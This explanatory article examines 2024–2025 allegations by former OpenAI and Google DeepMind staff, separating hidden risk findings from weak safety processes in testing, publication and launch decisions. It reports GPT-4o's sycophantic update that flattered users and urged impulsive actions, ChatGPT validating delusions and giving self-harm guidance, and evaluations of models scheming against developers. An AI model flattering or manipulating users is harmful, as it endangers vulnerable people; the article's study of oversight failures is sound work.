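# Hidden risk findings or weak safety processes: what former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff alleged in 2024 and 2025

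## Who made the allegations, and what separates a hidden finding from a weak process?

In 2024 and 2025, several former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publicly criticised how it handled the risks of its technology. A few people from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, joined them. The critics spoke through resignation posts, interviews, an open letter and testimony to the United States Senate. In June 2024, the New York Times reported that a group of them alleged a culture of "recklessness and secrecy" at OpenAI (reprinted in the NZ Herald).

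Recklessness and secrecy are different accusations. A reckless company may not know how dangerous its product is, because it never checked properly, while a secretive company may have checked, found something bad and kept quiet. People who hear both accusations together can easily mistake evidence of haste for evidence of a cover-up.

### What a developer does before a release

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Its engineers cannot tell from the code what a new model can do, so they have to test it. Some of these tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, measure whether the model could help cause serious harm, for example in biology or cyberattacks, or by acting on its own.

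Testers can question a model as it is, or they can first fine-tune it, which means training it further on specialised material, to learn what a determined user could get it to do. Press coverage that Goldbach (2025) reproduced on his blog gives virology data as an example of such material. Fine-tuning takes considerable resources, but it can reveal abilities that questioning alone misses.

OpenAI's rules for these tests are in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2023) issued the first version on 18 December 2023 and the second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025. Under the second version, the company tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It counts harm as severe only on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each category has two thresholds,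 "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole production cycle without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development.

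The results then go to people who all work for OpenAI or sit on its board. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

For events in 2022 and 2023, the more relevant body is the older Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel of OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, that was meant to review major models before deployment. Microsoft dated the board's procedures to 2021 in an account of its policies written for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its later use in products. Staff documented how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, and several models, including GPT-4, went through the process. When OpenAI released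 GPT-4 in March 2023, it had neither the Preparedness Framework nor the Safety and Security Committee. It formed the committee in 2024 and later made it an independent committee of OpenAI's board, as it announced in *An update on our safety & security practices*. Anyone judging a complaint about GPT-4 therefore has to apply the rules of that time, not the promises OpenAI made afterwards.

The public gets a system card, a report in which the developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Google calls its version a model card. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it promised to keep publishing its Preparedness findings with each frontier release. The company still chooses which tests to run, which results to describe and how to word them. Other developers have adopted similar policies. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared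 twelve such policies, looking for parts it had already found in those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, such as capability thresholds, protection of the trained model against theft, and limits on deployment.

Outsiders can test a released model, but they cannot rerun an evaluation on a version that the company kept in-house, or read the memo that followed it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, told senators in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) that without independent audits, lawmakers have only the "companies' own representations" to go on when they judge a developer's conduct and the safety of its systems, and that the safety frameworks were voluntary. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter of June 2024, described companies as having weak duties to share some of what they knew with governments and none to share it with civil society.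 In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but most of the critics were describing an earlier period, when disclosure was largely voluntary.

### The critics, and what they were placed to see

A former employee's evidence is most valuable on matters they handled directly. Among the former staff who made allegations, Steven Adler worked most closely on safety testing. *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a podcast interview by The Cognitive Revolution, divides his work at OpenAI into four parts: product safety, including the release of GPT-4; dangerous-capability evaluations; methods for identifying people and AI agents online; and readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI roughly as capable as a person across most work. He left in mid-November 2024, according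 to NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development*, and announced his departure the following January.

Jan Leike was more senior. He and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than people and dissolved in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024) that he complained about culture and priorities when he resigned. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, added that the company had failed to give the team computing power it had promised. William Saunders was an engineer on OpenAI's technical staff for three years and could describe its internal security firsthand. Daniel Kokotajlo forecast AI progress, and Miles Brundage and Rosie Campbell worked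 on policy. Any of them might have heard of an alarming test result, but a forecaster or policy researcher would have depended on colleagues to pass it on.

| Witness | Kind of witness | Role | Left | Subject of the public criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Former staff | Governance researcher, OpenAI | April 2024 | Racing to AGI; safety reviews that rarely slowed a release |
| William Saunders | Former staff | Research engineer, OpenAI | February 2024 | Rigour of testing; internal security |
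| Jan Leike | Former staff | Head of alignment, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety culture; resources for safety research |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Former staff | Superalignment researcher, OpenAI | By mid-May 2024 | Security against theft |
| Miles Brundage | Former staff | Head of AGI Readiness, OpenAI | October 2024 | Limits on publishing; corner-cutting across the industry |
| Rosie Campbell | Former staff | Policy researcher, OpenAI | Late 2024 | Changes in the company's culture; whether present safety methods will suffice |
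| Steven Adler | Former staff | Safety researcher and safety lead, OpenAI | November 2024 | Specially trained versions of models left untested |
| Ramana Kumar | Former staff | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | By June 2024 | Openness and protection for critics |
| Helen Toner | Former director | OpenAI board, from 2021 | November 2023 | Fragile internal guardrails; reliance on companies' word |
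| Tasha McCauley | Former director | OpenAI board | November 2023 | The chief executive's candour with the board |
| Unnamed press sources | Anonymous | Usually "people familiar" with events | Not public | Mostly the time allowed for testing |

Almost all of these allegations concern OpenAI. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of the names under a call to pause large AI experiments, lists Kumar as a DeepMind research scientist. Kumar later signed the Right to Warn letter as "formerly Google DeepMind", and Neel Nanda signed it as a current DeepMind employee. Because that letter addresses the whole industry, their two signatures are weak evidence of how DeepMind handled any particular model.

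The departures were also less alike than they look in the table. OpenAI reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information (Fortune, 2024), whereas Kokotajlo resigned in protest. Brundage left on good terms. His farewell post contained no overt attack on OpenAI, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had commented on a draft (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Brundage's remarks about corner-cutting concerned AI companies in general, so they are evidence about pressures on the industry rather than testimony that OpenAI hid anything.

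Toner and McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, sat on the nonprofit board that governed OpenAI and left after its failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Unlike a research engineer, a director can report first-hand what executives told the board. But a director usually has to rely on staff and executives to learn what a test found, or whether anyone ran it.

Some anonymous sources, such as the people who told Fortune that staff had nine days to test a new model, may have run the tests themselves. Readers can't check whether they did, or whether two newspapers spoke to the same person.

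### What would count as hiding a finding

A suppressed finding is a specific internal result showing dangerous model behaviour or capability, which decision-makers knew about and withheld from, or misdescribed to, people who relied on the company's account. An allegation has to meet three conditions to qualify:

1. A specific result existed.
2. Decision-makers knew of it.
3. People relying on the company did not hear of it, or heard something different.

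It can be hard to establish that a risk finding exists. Toner told the Senate that the science of measuring AI risk is "extremely immature", with no agreed method for assessing what dangers a model poses. Two honest researchers may therefore read the same score differently, and a manager who sincerely accepts the milder reading has not hidden the harsher one. It also matters whether managers knew about the result, because a bad result that never reaches anyone above a junior researcher points to a failure in reporting rather than a decision to conceal.

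The people who rely on the company include its board, partners such as Microsoft, governments, customers and the general public. They need an accurate account of the risk, but not every detail. A developer that announces that its model has crossed a biology threshold, but withholds the laboratory instructions the model produced, has not suppressed the finding.

A weak safety process is testing, review, security, governance or resourcing that falls short of what the company promised or what the risk calls for, whatever the tests find. A concealed process failure is a lapse in procedure or security that the company hides from its board, the public or a government. It differs from a hidden finding because the concealed information is about the lapse rather than about a model.

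One launch could fall under each heading, as in this invented example. A company is about to release a model called Heron and has promised in its published policy to run a biology test. One group of novices does a planning exercise with Heron, another does it with an ordinary search engine, and experts mark the results.

Suppose staff run the test and the Heron group does far better. The finding is suppressed if the head of research sends the figures to the chief executive, who then approves a system card stating that Heron gives novices no meaningful help.

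Suppose instead that the chief executive brings the launch forward a month to beat a rival, and staff never run the test. The system card describes the other tests and makes no claim about biology. That is a weak process. Heron may be as dangerous as before, but nobody at the company knows it.

Or suppose that staff skip the test and the chief executive falsely tells the board that the safety reviewers had judged it unnecessary. That is a concealed process failure. The chief executive has deceived the board about a procedure, but there is no result to hide because the test was never run.

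If a company never runs a test, it has no finding to hide. That doesn't excuse the company, because an executive who sees a bad result can at least delay the launch, while one who never ordered the test has no reason to. But it does change what an investigator should look for. Searching the company's files for Heron's missing biology scores would turn up nothing, and that would not show that Heron was safe.

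Adler's main complaint, in his essay *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, was that developers don't test versions of their models specially trained to show how far a model can go on a dangerous task, and so underestimate the risk. He praised OpenAI as the only company to have committed to such tests, but found its public reports unclear on whether it was running them. If he is right that the tests did not happen, the problem is a weak process, since OpenAI would have no results from them to hide.

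The groups can overlap, as Adler's case shows. He also said, in a remark that Goldbach reproduced, that if OpenAI was not keeping its commitment, "the public deserves to know". Failing to test a model is a weak process, and knowingly letting outsiders believe that the promised test took place would add a concealed process failure. A weak process can also lead to a suppressed finding, for example if staff rush a test, get a frightening result anyway and management hides it. Or management might cancel a full test because a small trial went badly. The trial is then a result, and silence about it can meet all three conditions.

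The hardest case to classify is an executive who avoids a test because he suspects what it would show. His motive is close to that of someone hiding a result, but he has only a suspicion, not a finding, so the case counts as a weak process unless he also misleads someone about it.

### How much weight each kind of evidence bears

The evidence for these allegations falls into five grades, from weakest to strongest: anonymous reports, named statements, sworn testimony, documents from the time, and company admissions.

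With an anonymous report, readers depend on the journalist's judgement of the source. Named critics risk their reputations, and others can check whether they were in a position to know. Sworn testimony adds a legal penalty for lying. The written statements that Toner and Saunders gave to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024 are nearly as strong as sworn testimony, since a knowingly false statement to Congress can be a crime even without an oath. Emails, test reports and minutes from the time have the advantage of predating the public dispute. A company's admission ranks highest because it goes against the company's own interests.

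The grades measure what a source risks by being wrong, not how close the source was to the event. Kokotajlo alleged under his own name that Microsoft had tried out a new model in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval, but he was repeating what others had told him, and a Microsoft spokesman denied that the trial used any OpenAI model. An anonymous witness might know more about that episode than he did.

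A strong evidence grade applies only to the specific claim being graded. When Kokotajlo resigned, he emailed his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The email, written at the time, is good evidence of why he left, but it doesn't mention any test result. Altman admitted in May 2024 that he was "genuinely embarrassed" about exit papers that barred departing staff from criticising the company. His admission settles a question about those papers but is not evidence of what OpenAI's evaluations found.

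The two charges also require different evidence. A critic can sometimes show that a process is weak by comparing a company's published promise with its system card and finding the promised test missing. To show that a company suppressed a finding, the critic needs the result itself or a witness who saw it, proof that decision-makers knew about it, and a record of what they told everyone else.

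## Did any former employee say that dangerous findings were hidden?

The best-known accusation that AI companies were hiding dangers comes from the open letter of 4 June 2024. Thirteen people signed it, eleven from OpenAI and two, Kumar and Nanda, from Google DeepMind. Five former OpenAI employees signed by name: Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six OpenAI signatories were anonymous, and four of them still worked at the company. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

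### What the signatories wrote, and what the headlines made of it

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* came closest to alleging concealment. It says that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can and cannot do, how well the protective measures work, and how high the risk of various harms is. Its signatories add, "We do not think they can all be relied upon to share it voluntarily."

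The signatories named no model, no test result and no executive who had seen such a result, so their letter does not meet even the first condition for a suppressed finding. Non-public information can also be good news, such as a test that found a model harmless. The word "all" leaves room for companies that would share what they know.

The headline of TIME's *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public* was stronger than the article itself. According to TIME, the group alleged that companies had information about the risks of their technology but had to disclose so little to governments that the systems' real capabilities remained secret. The article did not identify a secret capability, and such a capability would not necessarily be dangerous.

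The dangers that the signatories listed were also already public. They ranged from entrenched inequality and misinformation to the loss of control over autonomous AI systems, which the signatories thought could lead to human extinction. The signatories linked to statements in which AI companies had acknowledged these risks themselves. In one, which TIME quoted, Anthropic warned in March 2023 of "dire" consequences if an AI system far more competent than human experts pursued goals that conflicted with people's interests.

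Members of Congress also made the letter sound more specific than it was. Warren and Trahan (2024) wrote to Altman that a group of current and former employees had published an open letter announcing that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". That quotation comes from Kokotajlo's farewell email, where it was his own reason for resigning, and does not appear in the letter by the thirteen employees.

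In the interviews that accompanied the letter, the former employees mostly complained of haste. Saunders told the New York Times, in the article that the NZ Herald reprinted, that he had not signed up for an attitude of releasing things, seeing what happened and fixing them afterwards, which means a company learns about dangers at the same time as its customers. Kokotajlo did complain of secrecy, but in general terms. He wanted a democratically accountable structure in charge of building AGI, instead of a few private companies racing each other and "keeping it all secret".

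Casey Newton, a technology journalist, noticed the gap the same day. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), he warned that anyone looking for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed. The only specific complaint he could find in Kokotajlo's interview was the disputed claim about Microsoft's trial of a new model. Even if Kokotajlo was right, he was describing a missed approval rather than a hidden finding.

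Newton suggested that the charges might have felt "so thin" because the signatories' contracts with their employers forbade them to say more. He also expected people who already doubted the AI safety movement to see the letter as one more warning without evidence. Both readings fit the letter. If contracts kept the signatories quiet, nobody can tell from their silence whether OpenAI hid dangerous findings.

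The signatories asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. This gives a little more support to the suspicion that dangerous findings were hidden, since people who ask for that protection may already have something to share. But they may just want the protection in place before they need it, and the signatories accepted that staff should first try an anonymous internal and regulatory channel once an adequate one existed.

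OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest" AI systems and that it welcomed debate. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, the company also said it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, which at that time included company safety leaders as well as board members. The signatories had not identified any hidden finding, and neither of OpenAI's replies rebuts one. Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME.

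More specific claims followed in 2025. The claims that come closest to suppression concern research papers at Google DeepMind, economic research at OpenAI, and what OpenAI knew about ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable people. A later analysis of GPT-4o's persuasiveness mainly concerns how long OpenAI allowed for testing, and a 2023 breach that the company did not make public was mainly a security lapse, though both can look like hidden findings.

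### The blocked papers at Google DeepMind

Carlini, a security researcher who studies how attackers can make machine-learning systems misbehave, left Google DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years at Google and published part of the note he had sent to colleagues. *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) says that getting papers approved had become considerably harder since he joined. He believed that research on security flaws should be open by default, and that papers should be free of promotional language and "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". He said that DeepMind's leaders did not share either belief.

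This is first-hand testimony from a named former employee who worked on the kind of research that could embarrass a developer, and it is restrained. Carlini said he had managed to publish his papers by forcing his way through, whatever the rules were. He said he was leaving a fantastic job because its leadership's restrictions were "mildly annoying", a phrase he probably wouldn't have chosen if he had seen his employer hide a danger. He also declined to describe his internal complaints because he saw no compelling public interest in the details. He was moving to a competitor, Anthropic, and admitted that it had given him some special treatment. That gave him a reason to think well of Anthropic's publication policy, but it doesn't make his account of his former employer's policy wrong.

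Less than four weeks later, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules for releasing research. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's summary of the report, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement to get several approvals before publishing. According to the summary, three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or that showed weaknesses in Gemini, Google's AI model, compared with rivals such as GPT-4.

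Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports a slightly stronger claim from researchers, who said the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models. DeepMind defended the changes, telling the Financial Times that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

This kind of allegation fits suppression best. A paper contains results, so there is something specific to hide. Whoever blocks it has presumably read it, or at least a summary, and so knows what it found. Blocking it is also a deliberate way to keep it from the public.

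It is unclear from the summaries whether any of the results were dangerous. If a paper reported that Gemini scores lower than GPT-4 on a set of mathematics problems, Google might well prefer that customers not read it, but the result would put nobody at risk. A different paper might report that a few sentences of flattery can get Gemini to help plan a cyberattack. Both papers would reveal a weakness compared with a rival, but only the one about the cyberattack could be a suppressed dangerous finding. The title of one blocked paper, with the reviewer's reason for blocking it, would do more to settle the matter than accounts from several more anonymous scientists.

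Sherwood News also relayed the claim that DeepMind held back research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. This counts against the idea that DeepMind was trying to hide its own product's dangers, since that would give it no obvious reason to protect a competitor. Blocking both kinds of paper looks more like general commercial caution, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes the policy that way, as a stricter review for papers whose contents might interest competitors. If the papers about OpenAI's models described security flaws, though, the people using those models may have gone without a warning.

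An embargo can have a legitimate purpose. Security researchers commonly give a company time to repair a flaw before they publish it, because describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. Six months might be reasonable for that purpose. But the former scientists described a competitive motive, and an embargo for that reason could last long after the flaw was repaired.

Former DeepMind staff contributed little to the public dispute beyond Kumar's signature on a letter about the whole industry, Carlini's resignation post, and some anonymous accounts of publication rules that reached most readers second-hand. None of these describes how the company handled the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation. The evidence about OpenAI is much more extensive and concerns particular launches and managers, as well as the company's own admissions. It can't be applied to DeepMind, which has a different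 owner, different leaders and its own release procedures. The shortage of complaints from DeepMind staff could mean that they had less to complain about or that they had stronger reasons to keep quiet, so it doesn't show that DeepMind handled risk better.

### The economist who left OpenAI

The most explicit charge that OpenAI suppressed unwelcome research concerned the economic effects of AI rather than how a model behaves. In December 2025, Wired reported a dispute in the company's economic research team. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarises the accusation as censorship of the company's economic research to downplay the negative effects of AI.

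Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left in September after growing frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Wired's sources said at least one other member of the team had left in recent months.

Cunningham's farewell message is better evidence than most resignations leave, because he wrote it at the time for people who knew the work. But the public has it through unnamed sources, and in eWeek's account he named no particular study that the company stopped. Even if the company did stop a study that predicted heavy job losses, that finding would be about the labour market, not about a dangerous model.

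The episode is weak evidence about OpenAI's safety tests. An economist who cannot publish on jobs has not necessarily seen a biology evaluation, and OpenAI's written promise to publish its Preparedness findings with each frontier release does not cover economics. The episode is still relevant to whether OpenAI downplays the effects of AI in general. People who lose their living to a new technology suffer a real harm, and a company that shelves its own forecast of that harm leads outsiders to think it is smaller than the company's evidence suggests.

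### What OpenAI's testers noticed about ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt. It began restoring an earlier version the next day.

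OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, several scoring systems rate them, and the training process makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new score, together with other changes, weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

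Before launch, the new version did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each model to judge its manner, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Managers gave the good test results more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the new version, a decision OpenAI called "the wrong call".

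In this case, unlike at DeepMind, the decision and the reasons for it are on record. By OpenAI's own account, its process was weak, and the company admitted this quickly. The testers' unease was an internal warning, and the managers who approved the launch knew about it, but it was based on an impression of tone, not a measurement. OpenAI also admitted that it had failed to announce the update properly. Eight days after the rollout began, it told the public that it had overruled its testers. Simon Willison, a software developer who had criticised the company's first explanation as "relatively thin", was delighted with the second; Willison (2025) compared it to a good engineering report on a service failure.

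OpenAI's account may be incomplete. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and some anonymously. Staff called the new version HH, and four employees said users in the trial had been more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate people with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

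OpenAI, by contrast, said that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts can be true, since a discussion on Slack is not a formal objection in a launch review, and OpenAI did acknowledge that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But the statement may also have made a clear warning sound vague. In that case, outsiders heard something different from what managers had heard, and the episode would be much closer to a suppressed finding. The dated messages in that Slack channel could show which happened.

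The version OpenAI restored also had problems. It was a release from late March, known internally as GG, which OpenAI described on 2 May as having "more balanced responses". Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A customer who read only the 2 May statement would have got too favourable an impression of GG. But Altman had made his criticism in public, so it is difficult to call it hidden.

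### Warnings that nobody had measured

In March, before the April update, Altman and other OpenAI executives received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked several senior colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails had put the behaviour "on our radar".

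OpenAI did not know how common such conversations were because its investigations team was not yet looking for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The reporters later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. There is no sign in the reporters' account that OpenAI had a similar, unpublished count.

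The missing sycophancy test follows the same pattern. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Adler later wrote that anyone could check for sycophancy with less than $10 worth of computing power. A lack of resources therefore hardly excuses OpenAI's omission, which is a serious weakness in its process. Because OpenAI didn't run the test, managers had no sycophancy score to conceal.

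Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, described an alarming test result of her own. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, an app called Replika used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial companions, and Krueger worried that people were turning to the technology when they were mentally vulnerable. She tested how it handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

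Krueger reported a specific and dangerous result from a test she ran herself. Colleagues argued about the risks of AI companionship in memos and on Slack, so the concern spread well beyond one researcher. But her account does not show that OpenAI hid the finding. She did not say that OpenAI had denied the problem to Replika, its board or the public, and the company eventually parted ways with Replika. Her complaint was that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks that OpenAI already knew about.

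In a New York Times opinion article, republished by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, Adler recalled leading OpenAI's product safety team in the spring of 2021, when it discovered that a customer's text-based role-playing game was producing sexual fantasies, including some that involved children. Players started some of them, and the AI started others. In one analysis, more than 30 per cent of players' conversations were explicitly lewd. After months of debate, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses of its models. Adler told the story to explain the ban, and did not allege that OpenAI had covered anything up.

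Adler was an outsider to the events of 2025, having left OpenAI five months before the sycophantic update. He relied on a transcript for his work on one of the best-known cases, in which ChatGPT convinced a Canadian father named Allan Brooks that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Wilkins reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Adler began to doubt his own expertise as he read the transcript. It is good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote to Brooks, but it cannot show what OpenAI's managers knew at the time.

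In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had taken his own life after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. If its staff had measured that decline earlier, and executives had seen the measurements while telling users that the safeguards worked, this would meet all the conditions for a suppressed finding. If the company discovered the problem by investigating Raine's case, it had failed to test how people actually used its product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not establish which happened. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits, and internal documents that emerge from them may show whether it knew earlier.

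### The figures OpenAI released in October 2025

On 14 October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate" the serious mental health issues and would relax some of its restrictions. Thirteen days later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many people were affected. The table combines those estimates with the company's test results. The head counts are based on Altman's figure of 800 million weekly users.

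| Sign of risk | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Earlier GPT-5: acceptable answers on hard test | Updated GPT-5: acceptable answers on hard test | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% | 52% |
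| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The head counts cannot be added together, because one person can show more than one sign and be counted in several rows. They are also rough. OpenAI explained that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than ill ones. If 700 of a million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of everybody else would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. Counting the flags would then give more than twice the true number, while a stricter detector could miss most of the 700.

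Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because the people most vulnerable to constant validation are those prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5 to 15 per cent of the population. That estimate does not really conflict with OpenAI's figure, which counts people who showed signs of harm in a given week rather than everyone who might come to harm. An honest weekly figure can therefore still lead readers to underestimate how many people are exposed.

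The most damaging figure in the release is that the version of GPT-5 OpenAI launched in mid-August gave acceptable answers in only 27 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, and it warned that the failure rate did not represent ordinary use. Still, it voluntarily published an unfavourable result about a model that hundreds of millions of people had been using, once it had a better model to compare it with. OpenAI did not say when it first obtained the score. It would have more to explain if it had the score in August and waited until October to publish it than if it built the test in October.

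Adler's article came out the day after the figures, as Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics noted, so OpenAI cannot have released them in response to it. He called the release "a small step" but objected that OpenAI had left out the historical comparisons that would show whether things had improved. He asked for regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish on other safety matters. He wrote that he believed OpenAI wanted its products to be safe, but he accused it of having a record of ignoring well-known risks and of offering too little evidence for its reassurances.

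He was partly right. OpenAI compared its new model with older ones and estimated that answers falling short of its standards had become 65 to 80 per cent less common. But it published no earlier figures for the share of users in distress, and it did not reveal how common the bad answers had been before. A 65 per cent fall would leave 35 bad answers in every thousand if the earlier rate was one in ten, but only about one in three thousand if it was one in a thousand. Quarterly reports would allow comparisons over time only if OpenAI measured the same thing in the same way, and it had already warned that future measurements might not be directly comparable with past ones.

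## Was safety testing cut short before launches?

Former and current OpenAI staff said much more about rushed tests than about hidden results. The most detailed record concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, nearly five months after publishing its Preparedness Framework. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply the framework.

### One week in May 2024

Three people familiar with the tests told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the new evaluations for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and testers squeezed the evaluations into a week to meet it. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said, in the Sun Journal's reprint of the article. Before testing began, the company had invited employees to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the model.

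OpenAI disputed the critics' judgement more than their facts. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff and said OpenAI would allocate more time in future. A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, but he called the timing "squeezed" and said that this was "just not the best way to do it". People speaking for OpenAI therefore conceded how short the testing was, so that claim does not rest only on the three anonymous critics.

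The same representative described preparations that make the week look less careless. In April, he and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team rehearsed the tests for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the staff body that reviews the results, that the group would have little time to analyse them.

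The fallback was a sensible plan, and OpenAI could have kept its launch date even after a bad result. But the plan could only work if that result arrived before 13 May.

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) gave a harsher account in their Fortune article, *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*. Their sources said staff had nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. Safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches when they asked, but this time she said the date could not move. According to the sources, OpenAI wanted to upstage Google, which was due to present its own AI products on 14 May. OpenAI denied that competitors set its release timelines.

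The accounts also differ on whether testing was finished, which matters more than the gap between seven days and nine. The preparedness representative said his team had completed the tests, while Kahn and colleagues reported that testing was "not entirely concluded or verified" at launch and that the safety team had given only a preliminary judgement that the model was safe. Both accounts may be right, because a team can run every test and still have no time to check the scores. Beebom, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that researchers could not double-check their results.

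OpenAI also tested GPT-4o outside that week. Its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, who worked on successive versions from early March to late June. OpenAI also ran Preparedness tests during development, with "a final sweep" before launch. Much of the red teaming concerned GPT-4o's voice features, which OpenAI held back in May while it continued its safety work. Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, tested the text model's ability to act autonomously and to scheme against its developers only after OpenAI had released it to the public on 13 May. Apollo thought catastrophic scheming unlikely.

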